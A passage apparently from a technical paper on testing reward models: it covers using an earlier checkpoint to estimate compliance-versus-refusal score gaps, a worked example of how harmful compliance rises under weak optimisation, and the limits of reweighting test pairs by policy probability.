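An earlier or less safety-trained checkpoint of the same policy produces more varied responses while avoiding much of the difference in style. But its answers may be worse than the final policy's, which could make refusals look better by comparison. To account for the checkpoint's different refusal rate, the tester can measure the score gap between compliance and refusal on its responses, then use that gap and the final policy's compliance rate in the formula for weak optimisation. If compliance outscores refusal by 2 points on average and β is 10, harmful compliance rises by 0.02 percentage points from a starting rate of 0.1%, by 0.2 from 1% and by 1.8 from 10%. This calculation assumes that the score gap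 is the same for both versions of the policy, which the tester can check on prompts where each version sometimes complies and sometimes refuses.

Testers can also reweight existing responses by their probability under the policy. When training a reward model, Ackermann and colleagues weight each pair by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the starting policy, and update the weights as the policy changes. The same weighting could adapt a set of sampled test pairs to a new policy without new responses or labels.

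These weights become unreliable when the policies differ much, because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If a policy gives each token of a 200-token response a probability 5% lower than the model that wrote the response did, the weight is about 0.00004. A few pairs can then determine the whole result. Shang and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting the probabilities for length, but found that weighting did not consistently improve predictions. Hand-written responses have no known sampling probability to divide by, and many commercial models don't provide token probabilities.

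For best-of-N selection, the rank-based weights of Schweisthal and colleagues avoid the need for these probabilities, but they require fresh samples from the policy.

Even with perfect weights, reweighting gives almost no influence to responses the policy rarely produces. This suits predicting a light training run, but it removes most of what the curated pairs added. A tester who reweights the pairs should therefore also report the unweighted accuracy, especially if others may use the reward model with a different policy.
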